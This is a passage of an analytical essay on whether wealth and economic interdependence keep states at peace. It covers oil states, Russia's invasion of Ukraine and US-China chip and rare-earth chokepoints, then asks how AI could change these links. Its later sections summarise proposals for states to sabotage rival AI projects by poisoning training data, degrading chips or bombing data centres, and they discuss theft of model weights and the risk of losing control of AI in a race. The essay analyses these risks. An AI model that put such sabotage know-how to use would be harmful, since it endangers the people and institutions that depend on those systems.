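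Mousseau and colleagues could not reproduce McDonald's finding in their data on crises, whether or not they included life insurance in the equation. Their test does not refute him, because it covered crises rather than military disputes and had only about 124,000 observations, against more than 320,000 in most of their other tests. But his finding may hold only for military disputes. Evidence from states that depend on oil income supports the idea better.

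### Oil money

An oil state earns its income by selling oil abroad for hard currency, usually from a small number of government-owned wells, rather than by taxing millions of people who trade with strangers. When the price rises, the state's income can multiply within a year or two, with hardly any change in what its people do. Iraq's oil revenue rose from well under $1 billion in 1972 to about $26 billion in 1980, and in September 1980 Saddam Hussein invaded Iran.

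Jeff Colgan, a political scientist, studied whether this was typical. He counted as a petrostate any country whose net oil exports were worth at least 10% of its GDP. Petrostates took part in militarized disputes about 50% more often than other states. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, showed that the difference came from petrostates with revolutionary governments, such as Iraq, Libya under Muammar Qaddafi and Iran after 1979, which fought more than three times as often as a typical state. Other petrostates were not unusually aggressive.

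The two figures are consistent. If a quarter of petrostates were revolutionary and fought at three times the normal rate, and the rest fought at the normal rate, petrostates as a whole would fight 50% more often than other states. These proportions are hypothetical, but they show that a minority of petrostates could account for the whole increase.

Colgan's explanation is that revolutions tend to bring ambitious, risk-taking people to power, and oil money lets them buy off critics when a foolish war might otherwise remove them from office. Qaddafi fought in Chad on and off for a decade, lost badly in 1987 and stayed in power until 2011. Oil income also gives a government reason to avoid war, which could shut down its exports, and Colgan thinks this caution is the stronger influence in a conservative monarchy like Saudi Arabia.

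The study's main weakness is that there have been few revolutionary petrostates. Iraq, Iran and Libya supply many of the disputes, all three are in or near the Middle East, and Iraq and Iran were often fighting each other. Colgan's mechanism is plausible and his cases are well documented, but the figure of three describes only a few regimes.

### Oil near the border

Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner (2015) studied what happens to states that have something worth taking. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars*, they measured how far oilfields lay from the borders between neighbouring countries and compared these distances with conflicts since the Second World War.

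Conflict was more likely when one of the two countries had oil, and the closer the oil was to the border, the greater the risk. When both had oil, the risk was higher if one country's fields were much nearer the border than the other's. This makes sense if governments consider what they could capture. A field 20 kilometres from the border is a tempting target, whereas reaching one 800 kilometres away means conquering most of a country. If both countries' fields are equally exposed, each has as much to lose as to gain.

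This is some of the best evidence in the literature, because bad relations between neighbours can't change where oil formed. Governments do decide where to explore, and some drew their borders with oil in mind, but reverse causation is much less of a problem here than in any study that relies on trade or open markets.

Emily Meierding (2020), in *The Oil Wars Myth*, examined conflicts in oil-rich places from 1912 to 2010 and found that states hardly ever fought a major war mainly to seize oil. An invader has to capture damaged wells, hold them against local resistance, and persuade foreign buyers and investors to deal with it. Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990 is the closest case to a war for oil. Iraq had accused Kuwait of stealing oil from the Rumaila field, which crosses their border, and was deep in debt from its war with Iran. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months.

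The findings are compatible because oil near a border can give a country a reason to start a dispute, or worsen one that began over something else, without being the main reason for a full-scale war. Most of the conflicts that Caselli and colleagues counted were much smaller than the invasion of Kuwait.

### When the price goes up

Changes in the oil price are closer to an experiment with sudden wealth, because most exporters cannot set the price and it can double for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. Cullen Hendrix (2017), in *Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict*, found that oil exporters were involved in more disputes when prices were higher, while prices made little difference to other states. Above roughly $77 a barrel, adjusted for inflation, exporters were clearly more prone to disputes than other states.

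Some of the causation could run the other way, because wars in the Persian Gulf raise the price of oil. The Arab embargo after the war of October 1973 roughly quadrupled it, and the Iranian revolution and the Iran–Iraq war raised it again. Reverse causation is less of a problem for exporters far from the fighting, such as Venezuela. High oil prices are also not the whole explanation, because a government that has spent a windfall on soldiers still has them when the money stops. Iraq invaded Kuwait when oil was cheap and the Iraqi treasury was empty.

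Oil also seems to affect how governments deal with each other in peacetime. Michael Ross and Erik Voeten (2016) found that states that depend on oil exports join fewer international organisations and are less willing to accept the authority of international courts. They suggest that these states have less need to make binding promises because they can sell their oil whatever others think of them. This matters for the commitment problem, because an AI-rich state would also have to promise its neighbours not to exploit its lead.

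### Norway and the kinds of wealth

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and is now one of the richest countries. For about forty years, it disagreed with the Soviet Union, and then Russia, over who owned some 175,000 square kilometres of the Barents Sea, an area thought to hold oil and gas. The two countries split it roughly in half by treaty in 2010. Norway was a prosperous, law-bound democracy long before it had oil, with taxpayers who expected to be consulted, and the oil did not change that. It also belonged to NATO and faced a much stronger neighbour, so its institutions may not fully explain the peaceful outcome.

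Wealth went with peace where many people earned it through exchange with others and the government depended on them for revenue. The link was unreliable where the government owned the source of the money, and wealth could lead to conflict where that source was within a neighbour's reach. The evidence on border oil is strong, but it mostly concerns small conflicts. Peace among contract-intensive economies has no known exceptions, but nearly all these countries have also been democracies, and many were American allies under a nuclear umbrella, so it may reflect one unusual group of friendly countries. McDonald's evidence on state revenue is mixed, and Colgan's depends on a few governments.

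Studies disagree on whether greater wealth makes states more or less peaceful. Gartzke found that it reduced conflict between neighbours but increased it between distant states. Boehmer and Sobek found that states at first became more aggressive as they grew richer, then less aggressive. Mousseau found that wealth had no effect until he controlled for contracts, after which it made conflict more likely. Of the evidence reviewed here, these findings give the least support to Drexler's argument, which depends on how much there is to share.

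## Economic ties between rivals since 2014

In 1970 West Germany agreed to supply the Soviet Union with steel pipe in return for gas, which began to arrive in 1973. German governments kept buying Soviet and later Russian gas, and the policy became known as *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. Its supporters expected trade to give Moscow a reason to keep the peace. Some also hoped, as Cobden had, that contact with a freer country would gradually change Russia itself. Angela Merkel, chancellor from 2005 to 2021, later said she had never believed in change through trade, only in connection through it.

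By 2021 Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports, a larger share than when it seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. A second Russian gas pipeline under the Baltic, Nord Stream 2, was ready to open. The EU and Russia traded goods worth about €258 billion that year, including €99 billion of Russian fuel. That trade was worth about a sixth of Russia's GDP and less than 2% of the EU's. In 1913 Germany's trade with its three main future enemies came to about 12% of its national product, so by this simple measure Russia had more to lose in 2022 than Germany had in 1914.

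Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 despite its economic ties with Europe. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, and cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. They did not restrict gas imports at first because Europe needed the gas. Russia then cut off most of the supply. It stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria in April, reduced the flow to Germany in stages from June, and ended it around the start of September. The European wholesale gas price peaked in August at more than ten times its usual level before 2021. EU imports of Russian gas fell from about 150 billion cubic metres in 2021 to 43 billion in 2023.

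### Two readings of the invasion

On the simplest reading, interdependence failed. Germany had pursued peace through trade with Moscow for half a century, and Russia still started the largest war in Europe since 1945. The ties also seem to have restrained Germany rather than Russia. Germany opposed a ban on Russian gas in the first months of the war because its factories depended on it, while Russia used that dependence against Germany.

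Defenders of the commercial peace can reply that Russia invaded Ukraine, not Germany, and that by 2022 Russia and Ukraine traded much less than they once had. On Oneal and Russett's measure, their interdependence fell from about 1.7% of GDP in 2013 to 0.7% in 2021. Ukraine had stopped buying gas directly from Russia in 2015 and had moved much of its trade to the EU. *Trade policy in the shadow of war* (Thoenig 2024) analyses the two countries with a model in which dependence on each other's imports makes war less likely, while dependence on the rest of the world tends to make it more likely. In that model, the fall in trade between them and Ukraine's shift to the EU would both have weakened the restraint on Russia.

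The starting figure weakens this reply. In Oneal and Russett's data, 1.25% was enough to put two neighbours among the most interdependent tenth, so Russia and Ukraine were closely tied by the standards of the statistical studies when Russia took Crimea. That conflict caused much of the later decline in trade. The American Economic Association's *War, trade, and social ties* (2023) describes a study in which Vasily Korovkin and Alexey Makarin compared Ukrainian firms' trade with Russia before and after 2014. Trade fell most for firms in districts with few ethnic Russians, even far from the fighting, which they attribute to a loss of trust. Blaming the 2022 invasion on weak trade would repeat the mistake of looking only at trade between Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1913.

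A better version of the reply is that Moscow expected to lose little trade by invading. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the EU restricted loans, arms sales and oil technology but not gas, and European companies signed the agreement to build Nord Stream 2 the following year. Russia's invasion plans allowed about ten days to take Ukraine, according to RUSI, a British defence institute that studied them. If the war had been short and the sanctions mild, Russia would have lost little of its European trade. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting the sanctions could have thought of the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves. Moscow had spent years preparing for sanctions, yet it left about half of those reserves where Western governments could freeze them.

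Russia was also less vulnerable than its trade figures suggested. It earned much more from oil than from gas, and it could ship the oil by tanker to India and China when Europe stopped buying. Its economy shrank by 1% to 2% in 2022 and grew the next year. Gas was harder to redirect because the pipelines from the western Siberian fields ran to Europe. Gazprom, the state gas company, reported an annual loss for 2023, its first in more than twenty years. Europe, too, was less vulnerable than many Germans had feared. It bought liquefied gas by ship and used less gas overall.

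Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is weak evidence against the claim that a state will avoid a war it expects to be expensive, but strong evidence against the German policy, which assumed that buying a lot of gas would deter Russia. Deterrence depended on Russia believing that its customers would stop buying if it invaded, which became less believable the more gas Germany bought.

Mistaken expectations cannot explain everything, though. By September 2022 Russia's leaders knew what Russia was losing in the war, and they called up 300,000 more men. Their decision to keep fighting is partly consistent with the commercial peace theory, because stopping the war would not have brought back trade with Europe. But Putin had written in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a leader who fights for that reason may accept a large economic loss.

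### Hubs and chokepoints

Western governments could freeze Russia's money because most international payments pass through a few institutions under their control. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) had explained how this gives some states power over others. Economic networks tend to grow around hubs, since a new bank will join the messaging system that other banks already use. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to coerce those who depend on it. This is called weaponized interdependence, and the term also covers coercion through control of a supply chain.

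Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can exploit control of a hub in an economic network. It can read the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could watch every inmate. The United States did this with payment records after the attacks of September 2001. A government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, as when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

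To cut other countries off from a network, a government needs a hub on its territory and suitable laws and agencies. American officials could watch internet traffic, for example, but had no legal power to make American internet companies cut other countries off. The method also works badly for goods like oil, which have many sellers and no central point.

This differs from the dependence Baldwin described, in which a country needs something from a particular partner. Iran hardly traded with the United States, but American sanctions hurt it badly because its customers' banks needed dollars. Studies that measure trade between pairs of countries would miss this vulnerability.

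Farrell and Newman expected targets to protect themselves. When Western governments threatened in 2014 to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia began to build its own payment-messaging system. In 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The Trump administration soon reversed course, but Farrell and Newman think the ban led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

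### Chips against rare earths

American goods trade with China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022 and fell to about $415 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the two countries used their positions in two supply chains against each other.

The United States has leverage in advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, a Taiwanese company (TSMC) manufactures them, and a Dutch company (ASML) makes the machines that print the finest circuits. All three rely on American technology, so the United States claims authority over many chips and machines made abroad. China has leverage in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets used in cars, wind turbines and missiles. According to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91%.

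| Date | American measures | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them | |
| December 2024 | Adds more tools and fast memory chips | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| October–November 2025 | Agrees a one-year truce | Announces much wider rare-earth controls, then suspends them |
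| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of the H200, a stronger chip | |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad | Extends its suspensions until January 2027 |

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits, but the government stopped its sale anyway, then reversed the decision after three months (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In early 2026 President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

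Few H200s seem to have reached China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar chips from its competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two companies had asked to sell. But in July an American official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

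The November 2026 rule addressed a loophole that let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* explains that data centres, chip factories and exporters must check whether a company or person in a restricted country owns their customers. These checks let the government learn who is using the chips as well as restrict access to them. China's licences work in a similar way. In 2025, foreign companies complained that Chinese officials wanted detailed information about their products and customers before approving rare earth shipments.

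### Restraint, or a race to get free

The best evidence that mutual chokeholds restrain both sides comes from October 2025. China announced export controls that would cover foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within three weeks he met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and both governments backed down. The United States also suspended a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. American officials had presented the blacklist as a national security measure, so the Chinese threat affected more than trade policy.

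The restraint held in November 2026 under more pressure. China threatened countermeasures after the new American chip rule, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was about to run out. Analysts quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought China had good reason to hold back, because reimposing rare earth controls would destroy the truce. Eight days after the rule, China extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

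But China kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales for American military use. Rare-earth shipments in November were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). The two governments extended their one-year truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, so a company deciding whether to build a factory cannot rely on it.

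Both countries have also been trying to depend less on each other. China set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry in 2024, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States allowed its sale again. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. Bessent had a reason to play down demand, because critics were attacking the administration for permitting the sales. But Chinese companies are unlikely to turn down better chips unless they expect to lose access again or their government tells them to. On the American side, the Pentagon bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials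 in 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price for its rare earths for ten years.

These efforts make the restraint temporary. Suppose two rivals can each cost the other 2% of its income by stopping supplies, and this keeps both from doing so. If one expects to reduce its exposure to 0.5% within five years, the other's threat is losing force. The other can use the threat to win concessions while it still works, or hurry to find other suppliers too. Either response would end the arrangement that had kept both sides careful, though neither is war.

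In the bargaining models, a government that reduces its dependence on a rival can resist more demands but has less reason to settle disputes. In the model that Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) apply to the United States and China, both the concessions a country must make to avoid war and the chance of settling a dispute depend on its opportunity cost of war. Feng and colleagues' estimate implies that a fall in trade as large as the one between 2022 and 2025 would go with a risk of conflict about 30% higher. That figure is probably too high for the United States and China, because some Chinese goods now reach American buyers through Vietnam and Mexico.

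The chokeholds have mostly restrained economic measures, so it is hard to tell whether they make war less likely. China has held several large military exercises around Taiwan since 2022. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which would make them cautious even if they did not trade. Their armed forces have shown some signs of caution, holding talks in November 2026 about avoiding unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. In December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). His statement offered reassurance about the fear that Copeland's theory treats as dangerous, but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

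### A dialogue about AI

In September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

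In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

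These agreements are useful if they prevent an accident or a misunderstanding, but they don't cover who will own the most advanced AI or how the two countries would share the wealth from it. Drexler's argument depends on the two countries settling these questions. The United States moved further from a settlement when it issued the new restrictions on computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent described the American aim as "de-risk, not to decouple", and both governments now treat the most advanced chips as a risk.

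### How much trade the hostility has cost

In *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) estimated how much trade has been put at risk by hostility between countries over the last decade. They used a database that automatically codes the world's news reports as friendly or hostile events between countries. The database tends to mistake routine dealings for hostility, especially between friendly countries that get a lot of press coverage, so they corrected it against a smaller dataset checked by people. They then divided each month's hostility between each pair of countries into fighting, military threats and movements, disputes over trade and sanctions, and ordinary diplomatic friction.

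Fighting and trade disputes both reduced trade substantially. Diplomatic friction made up most of the hostility but had no detectable effect on trade. Retaliation added to the losses over several months. The worsening of relations since 2015 had put about $334 billion of trade at risk. Half of that was between the United States and China: $167 billion, or more than a quarter of what the two countries traded in 2015.

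Econbrowser's *Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui* puts the trade lost to disputes between countries at about 2.4% of world trade in 2015, but warns that this overstates the loss because it ignores trade diverted to other countries. The finding about trade disputes is also not very surprising, because tariffs and sanctions are meant to reduce trade. *How War Distorts International Trade*, by Capoani, Shnaider and Martini (2026), describes a similar pattern in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine. Government policy did much to isolate Russia, while the EU's single market helped its members trade more with each other instead.

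Over the decade, the share of hostility that consisted of trade disputes and sanctions nearly doubled. Relations between Russia and Ukraine became militarized long before 2022, while the confrontation between the United States and China has been overwhelmingly economic. An optimist could see tariffs as a substitute for military force, since heavy trade lets governments hurt each other without killing anyone. But the figures show only that economic coercion is growing as a share of hostility, and a government that has run out of economic threats may still have a dispute to settle.

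### What voters make of a rival's gains

Ito had no direct evidence for his idea that voters restrain governments from attacking good customers. In a 2010 study of survey data, Katja Kleinberg and Benjamin Fordham found some support for it, as Americans who stood to gain from trade with China tended to be less hostile towards China. However, people who like a country may also be more likely to favor trading with it, and a survey taken at one time cannot easily separate the two effects.

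Survey experiments get around this by describing a situation to respondents and changing one detail at random, so any difference in the answers must come from that detail. *Trade cooperation, exclusion, and public perceptions of conflict*, a 2026 study of China and the United States, varies who belongs to a trade agreement to test whether including or excluding a country changes how people see the country responsible and what they expect from relations with it. Advanced chips are a similar case, since the United States shares them with some countries and withholds them from others. However, a person can expect a war and still oppose it, so expecting bad relations is not the same as being willing to fight.

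In 2018, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey demonstrated a weakness in such experiments. People who read that a country is a democracy also assume other things about it that the description doesn't mention. Someone who reads that a country trades heavily with their own may similarly assume that it is friendly or an ally, and oppose attacking it for that reason.

A 2017 experiment by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim bears more directly on the AI abundance argument. They described trade policies to Americans and varied who would gain and who would lose. Respondents cared more about gains to Americans than to foreigners, and those who saw the world as a competition between countries preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both. The experiment concerned trade rather than war, but these preferences resemble those of the state in the earlier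 example that cares only about its share, and growth may do nothing to restrain such a state.

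## How AI would change the links between wealth and peace

Wealth might deter a state from war because the state would have more to lose, less to gain from conquest, or firms and investors who would object. Growth can also cause wars by strengthening one state faster than another. AI would affect all four links, and some of the effects would weaken the case for optimism.

### States that need each other less

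Optimists mostly rely on the opportunity cost of war, and Drexler's thousandfold expansion is the boldest version of that argument. Some writers who worry about AI accept part of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grant in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that growth might ease tensions and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write mostly about threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but conclude that leaders enriched by AI would see more to gain from economic interdependence.

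The opposite could also happen. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents stories in which AI leads to the deaths of nearly all humans, as possibilities to avoid rather than forecasts. In one story, countries trade less because robots take over much of mining, manufacturing, farming and arms production, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Governments also give up some trade that would still be profitable because they want to be independent. Each country comes to see the others as expendable and expects them to see it the same way. Diplomacy through trade then becomes less effective, and each country's preparations for war alarm the rest.

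AI could plausibly reduce trade in goods that countries import because foreign labour is cheap. Suppose the sewing in a shirt costs $6 in Germany and $1 in Bangladesh, and shipping costs $1. Germany saves $4 by importing the shirt. If a robot can sew it for 50 cents in either country, importing the shirt costs $1 more than making it in Germany.

Some governments already pay extra for economic independence. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives the example of a 2022 Chinese order that state organisations use only Chinese-made computers. Automation would make such policies cheaper. A government that would not give up 10% of national income to make nearly everything at home might give up 2%.

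But robots can't mine a metal that a country doesn't have, and some factories are too expensive for every country to build its own. So far, AI has made countries more dependent on a few foreign suppliers, especially for chips. Dependence could therefore rise for years before it fell, and the scenario includes little detail on how long that would take.

Even a country that imported nothing would still have cities and data centres to lose. In the self-sufficiency scenario, a war would not interrupt trade, but it would still stop growth. That prospect restrains a government only if it thinks the fighting would reach home or disrupt the economy. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, governments promote fights between drone fleets because these are cheaper and kill fewer people. A rich state might afford such a war with a tiny share of its income, so automation could make small wars cheaper even as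 abundance gave countries more to lose in a large one. Leaders might misjudge which kind they were starting. In the story, they program their drones to counterattack automatically when a rival crosses a line, and each counterattack crosses another line until the war is global.

### Seizing, wrecking and copying

Hendrycks and colleagues think a nation's power may come to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has, because AI agents running on those chips could do the work of skilled workers. If so, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, looks like the most valuable territory a conqueror could take. But an invader would probably struggle to run the plants. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had an interest in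 discouraging an invasion, but his claim fits Brooks's argument about dispersed production.

An invader could still gain by depriving its rivals of the chips. Suppose the United States and its allies use 100 units of advanced chips a year, 80 of them from Taiwan, and China uses 40, 10 of them from Taiwan. If a war wrecked the plants, the United States and its allies would be left with 20 units a year and China with 30. China would have fewer chips than before but more than its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument without the numbers. They say that China invests as much in its chip industry every year as the United States did through its CHIPS Act, and that an invasion could therefore give China a decisive advantage in AI.

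The advantage would take time to appear, because chips already in Western data centres would keep working. China would also risk sanctions and a war with a nuclear power. Its claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, so chips are at most an added motive.

Hendrycks and colleagues want Western countries to build their own advanced chip plants. This would reduce what China could gain by destroying Taiwan's plants, but also what the United States would lose if Taiwan fell, and perhaps American willingness to defend the island. Whether war would become less likely depends on which effect is stronger.

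Data centres are also easier to destroy than to capture and use. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long. An occupier could take the chips, as the Soviet Union took East German machinery, but chip designers could make chips that work only with the owner's permission.

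Liberman's cases of occupation cannot show whether automating factories and mines would make conquest more profitable. The occupiers he studied made people work by controlling their wages and food. Robots need neither, and they don't emigrate, so an occupier might extract more from an automated economy with less repression. But an owner who could lock the software from abroad could stop production more effectively than the striking miners of the Ruhr did in 1923. Conquest would be profitable only if the occupier controlled the software as well as the machines.

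Cheap energy probably reduces the gains from conquest. Oil is concentrated in a few countries, sometimes near a border, while most countries have enough sunlight to generate a lot of their own power. But the minerals used in solar panels, batteries and chips may still be worth fighting over.

A trained AI system consists of numbers called model weights, which a thief can copy without sending an army. The thief then needs only enough chips to run the copy. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in a messaging app or a phone would let a spy into most AI companies. Theft could therefore give a lagging state much of what it might otherwise fight for. It also undermines Brooks's argument that skills are hard to seize, because a stolen model, unlike an engineer, cannot refuse to work.

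### Fewer taxpayers, fewer firms

The studies of capitalism and oil suggested that wealth restrains governments best when many people earn it and the government needs their taxes. AI could concentrate income instead. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if some bottlenecks remain, people with the scarce skills to deal with them could capture most of the gains. If AI removes the bottlenecks, most of the gains could go to whoever owns the data centres. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly forecasts that value from research will concentrate in a few rich companies and leading states unless countries agree on new arrangements.

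A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies, or owned them, would need its citizens less, as an oil state does. It might also need fewer of them as soldiers. Armies of drones would remove the public's fear of casualties and the restraint that Rowe attributed to the high cost of soldiers.

The companies themselves might object to a war, and a handful of firms can lobby more easily than millions of taxpayers. But the firms with the most to gain from AI do not reliably favour good relations with a rival country. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, much as German exporters wanted British ones before 1914. Other firms can gain from fear of China because it brings them government support or lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare this to earlier cases in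 which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. They accept that some people who promote the idea believe it. They think China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be racing to build superintelligence, though its secret plans could differ.

AI could strengthen the signal of resolve that a government sends by accepting market losses during a confrontation, since a crisis over Taiwan would hit the share prices of companies that depend on its chips. If a state owned its AI industry, though, rivals might have no share price to watch. Either way, the effect on the risk of war would probably be small, because Dafoe and Kelsey found little sign that such signals explain the peace among countries with open markets.

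Critch and Tsimerman also imagine companies that do not need people. Their robots mine the materials to build more robots, their staff become more loyal to the company than to the country, and governments feel threatened. One company destroys foreign spy drones and attacks the facilities they came from without its government's permission, which leads to fighting between companies and governments. For this to happen, robots would have to be able to do nearly all physical work and a government would have to let a private company acquire an army, so it is much less likely than ordinary lobbying.

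Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could use or rent out. People could then withhold their computing power as workers now withhold their labour, which would restore some of their leverage. The keys would restrain a government more than cash payments, which it could stop, but only if the government could not override them.

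### Fear of a decisive lead

Fast growth turns a small lead in time into a large lead in strength. Suppose two states follow the same path and one is a year behind. If strength grows by 3% a year, the leader is 3% stronger. If it doubles every year, the leader is twice as strong. So the follower's independence may be in greater danger even while it gets richer faster than ever before.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two kinds of lead that AI could produce. One would let a state overpower its rivals with cyberattacks or drones while nuclear deterrence still held. The other, which they call a strategic monopoly, would end nuclear deterrence, for instance by letting a state locate a rival's submarines or shoot down its missiles. They think some leaders would act before a rival got that far. As precedents, they note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union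 and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. States have attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but none has attacked the homeland of a nuclear-armed great power to stop it from developing a new technology.

Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Doubt about superintelligence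 therefore protects the peace for now, because leaders who don't believe in it have no reason to fear a rival's version. It also weakens Drexler's argument, because those leaders have no reason to expect a thousandfold expansion.

AI is hard to count, unlike missiles, so two governments could reach different views about who is ahead. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had hacked its systems. Rendall and colleagues think both could go to war, each believing it would probably win, the case of mutual overconfidence in Fearon's theory. They think an even graver danger is that a race would lead both countries to neglect safety and lose control of AI.

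Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a threatening AI project rather than go to war over it. A state could corrupt the training data, make chips fail, attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. They argue that the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying to dominate the others, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

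The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect. Nuclear deterrence works partly because using the weapons would be ruinous for everyone, whereas a state loses little by carrying out sabotage. In the ten-period bargaining example, the declining state kept the peace only if it would lose enough by fighting. It would lose far less by launching a cyberattack than by going to war, so it might well launch one, and the victim would then have to decide how to respond. Repeated sabotage would also delay the growth that is supposed to make peace attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues accept such a delay for superintelligence, which they would like states to develop slowly and under joint supervision once relations have improved.

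### Defence, short leads and shared benefits

Drexler responds to the fear of a decisive lead by arguing that AI could make defence much stronger than attack. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he gives illustrative payoffs for two great powers. If both settle for defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks superiority, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek superiority, each could gain or lose 100. He says that well-informed states with confidence in each other would choose defence, but that states don't because they think it is technically impossible.

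Taken literally, though, Drexler's numbers favour seeking superiority. If the rival settles for defence, seeking superiority brings 100 rather than 95, and if the rival also seeks superiority, it brings an even chance of gaining or losing 100 rather than a certain loss of 100. His argument therefore depends on defences that work well enough to change the payoffs. If attacking a well-defended rival brings 100 when it succeeds and −100 when it fails, an attacker would need a success chance above 97.5% to prefer attacking to a certain 95. His argument is strong if AI can provide such defences and each side can verify what the other is building.

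The result also depends on how much a government values winning. Drexler notes that his figures measure material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." If winning were worth 300 instead of 100, an attacker would need only about a 49% chance of success.

He suggests that a state that sees the possibility of mutual defence should press one that doesn't, mainly by warning it how dangerous an arms race would be. If the other state understands the offer and still refuses, he would take this as a sign of hostile intent and regard further military preparations as a natural response. But the other state may refuse because it suspects a trick, and further preparations would worsen the lack of trust that he himself lists as an obstacle.

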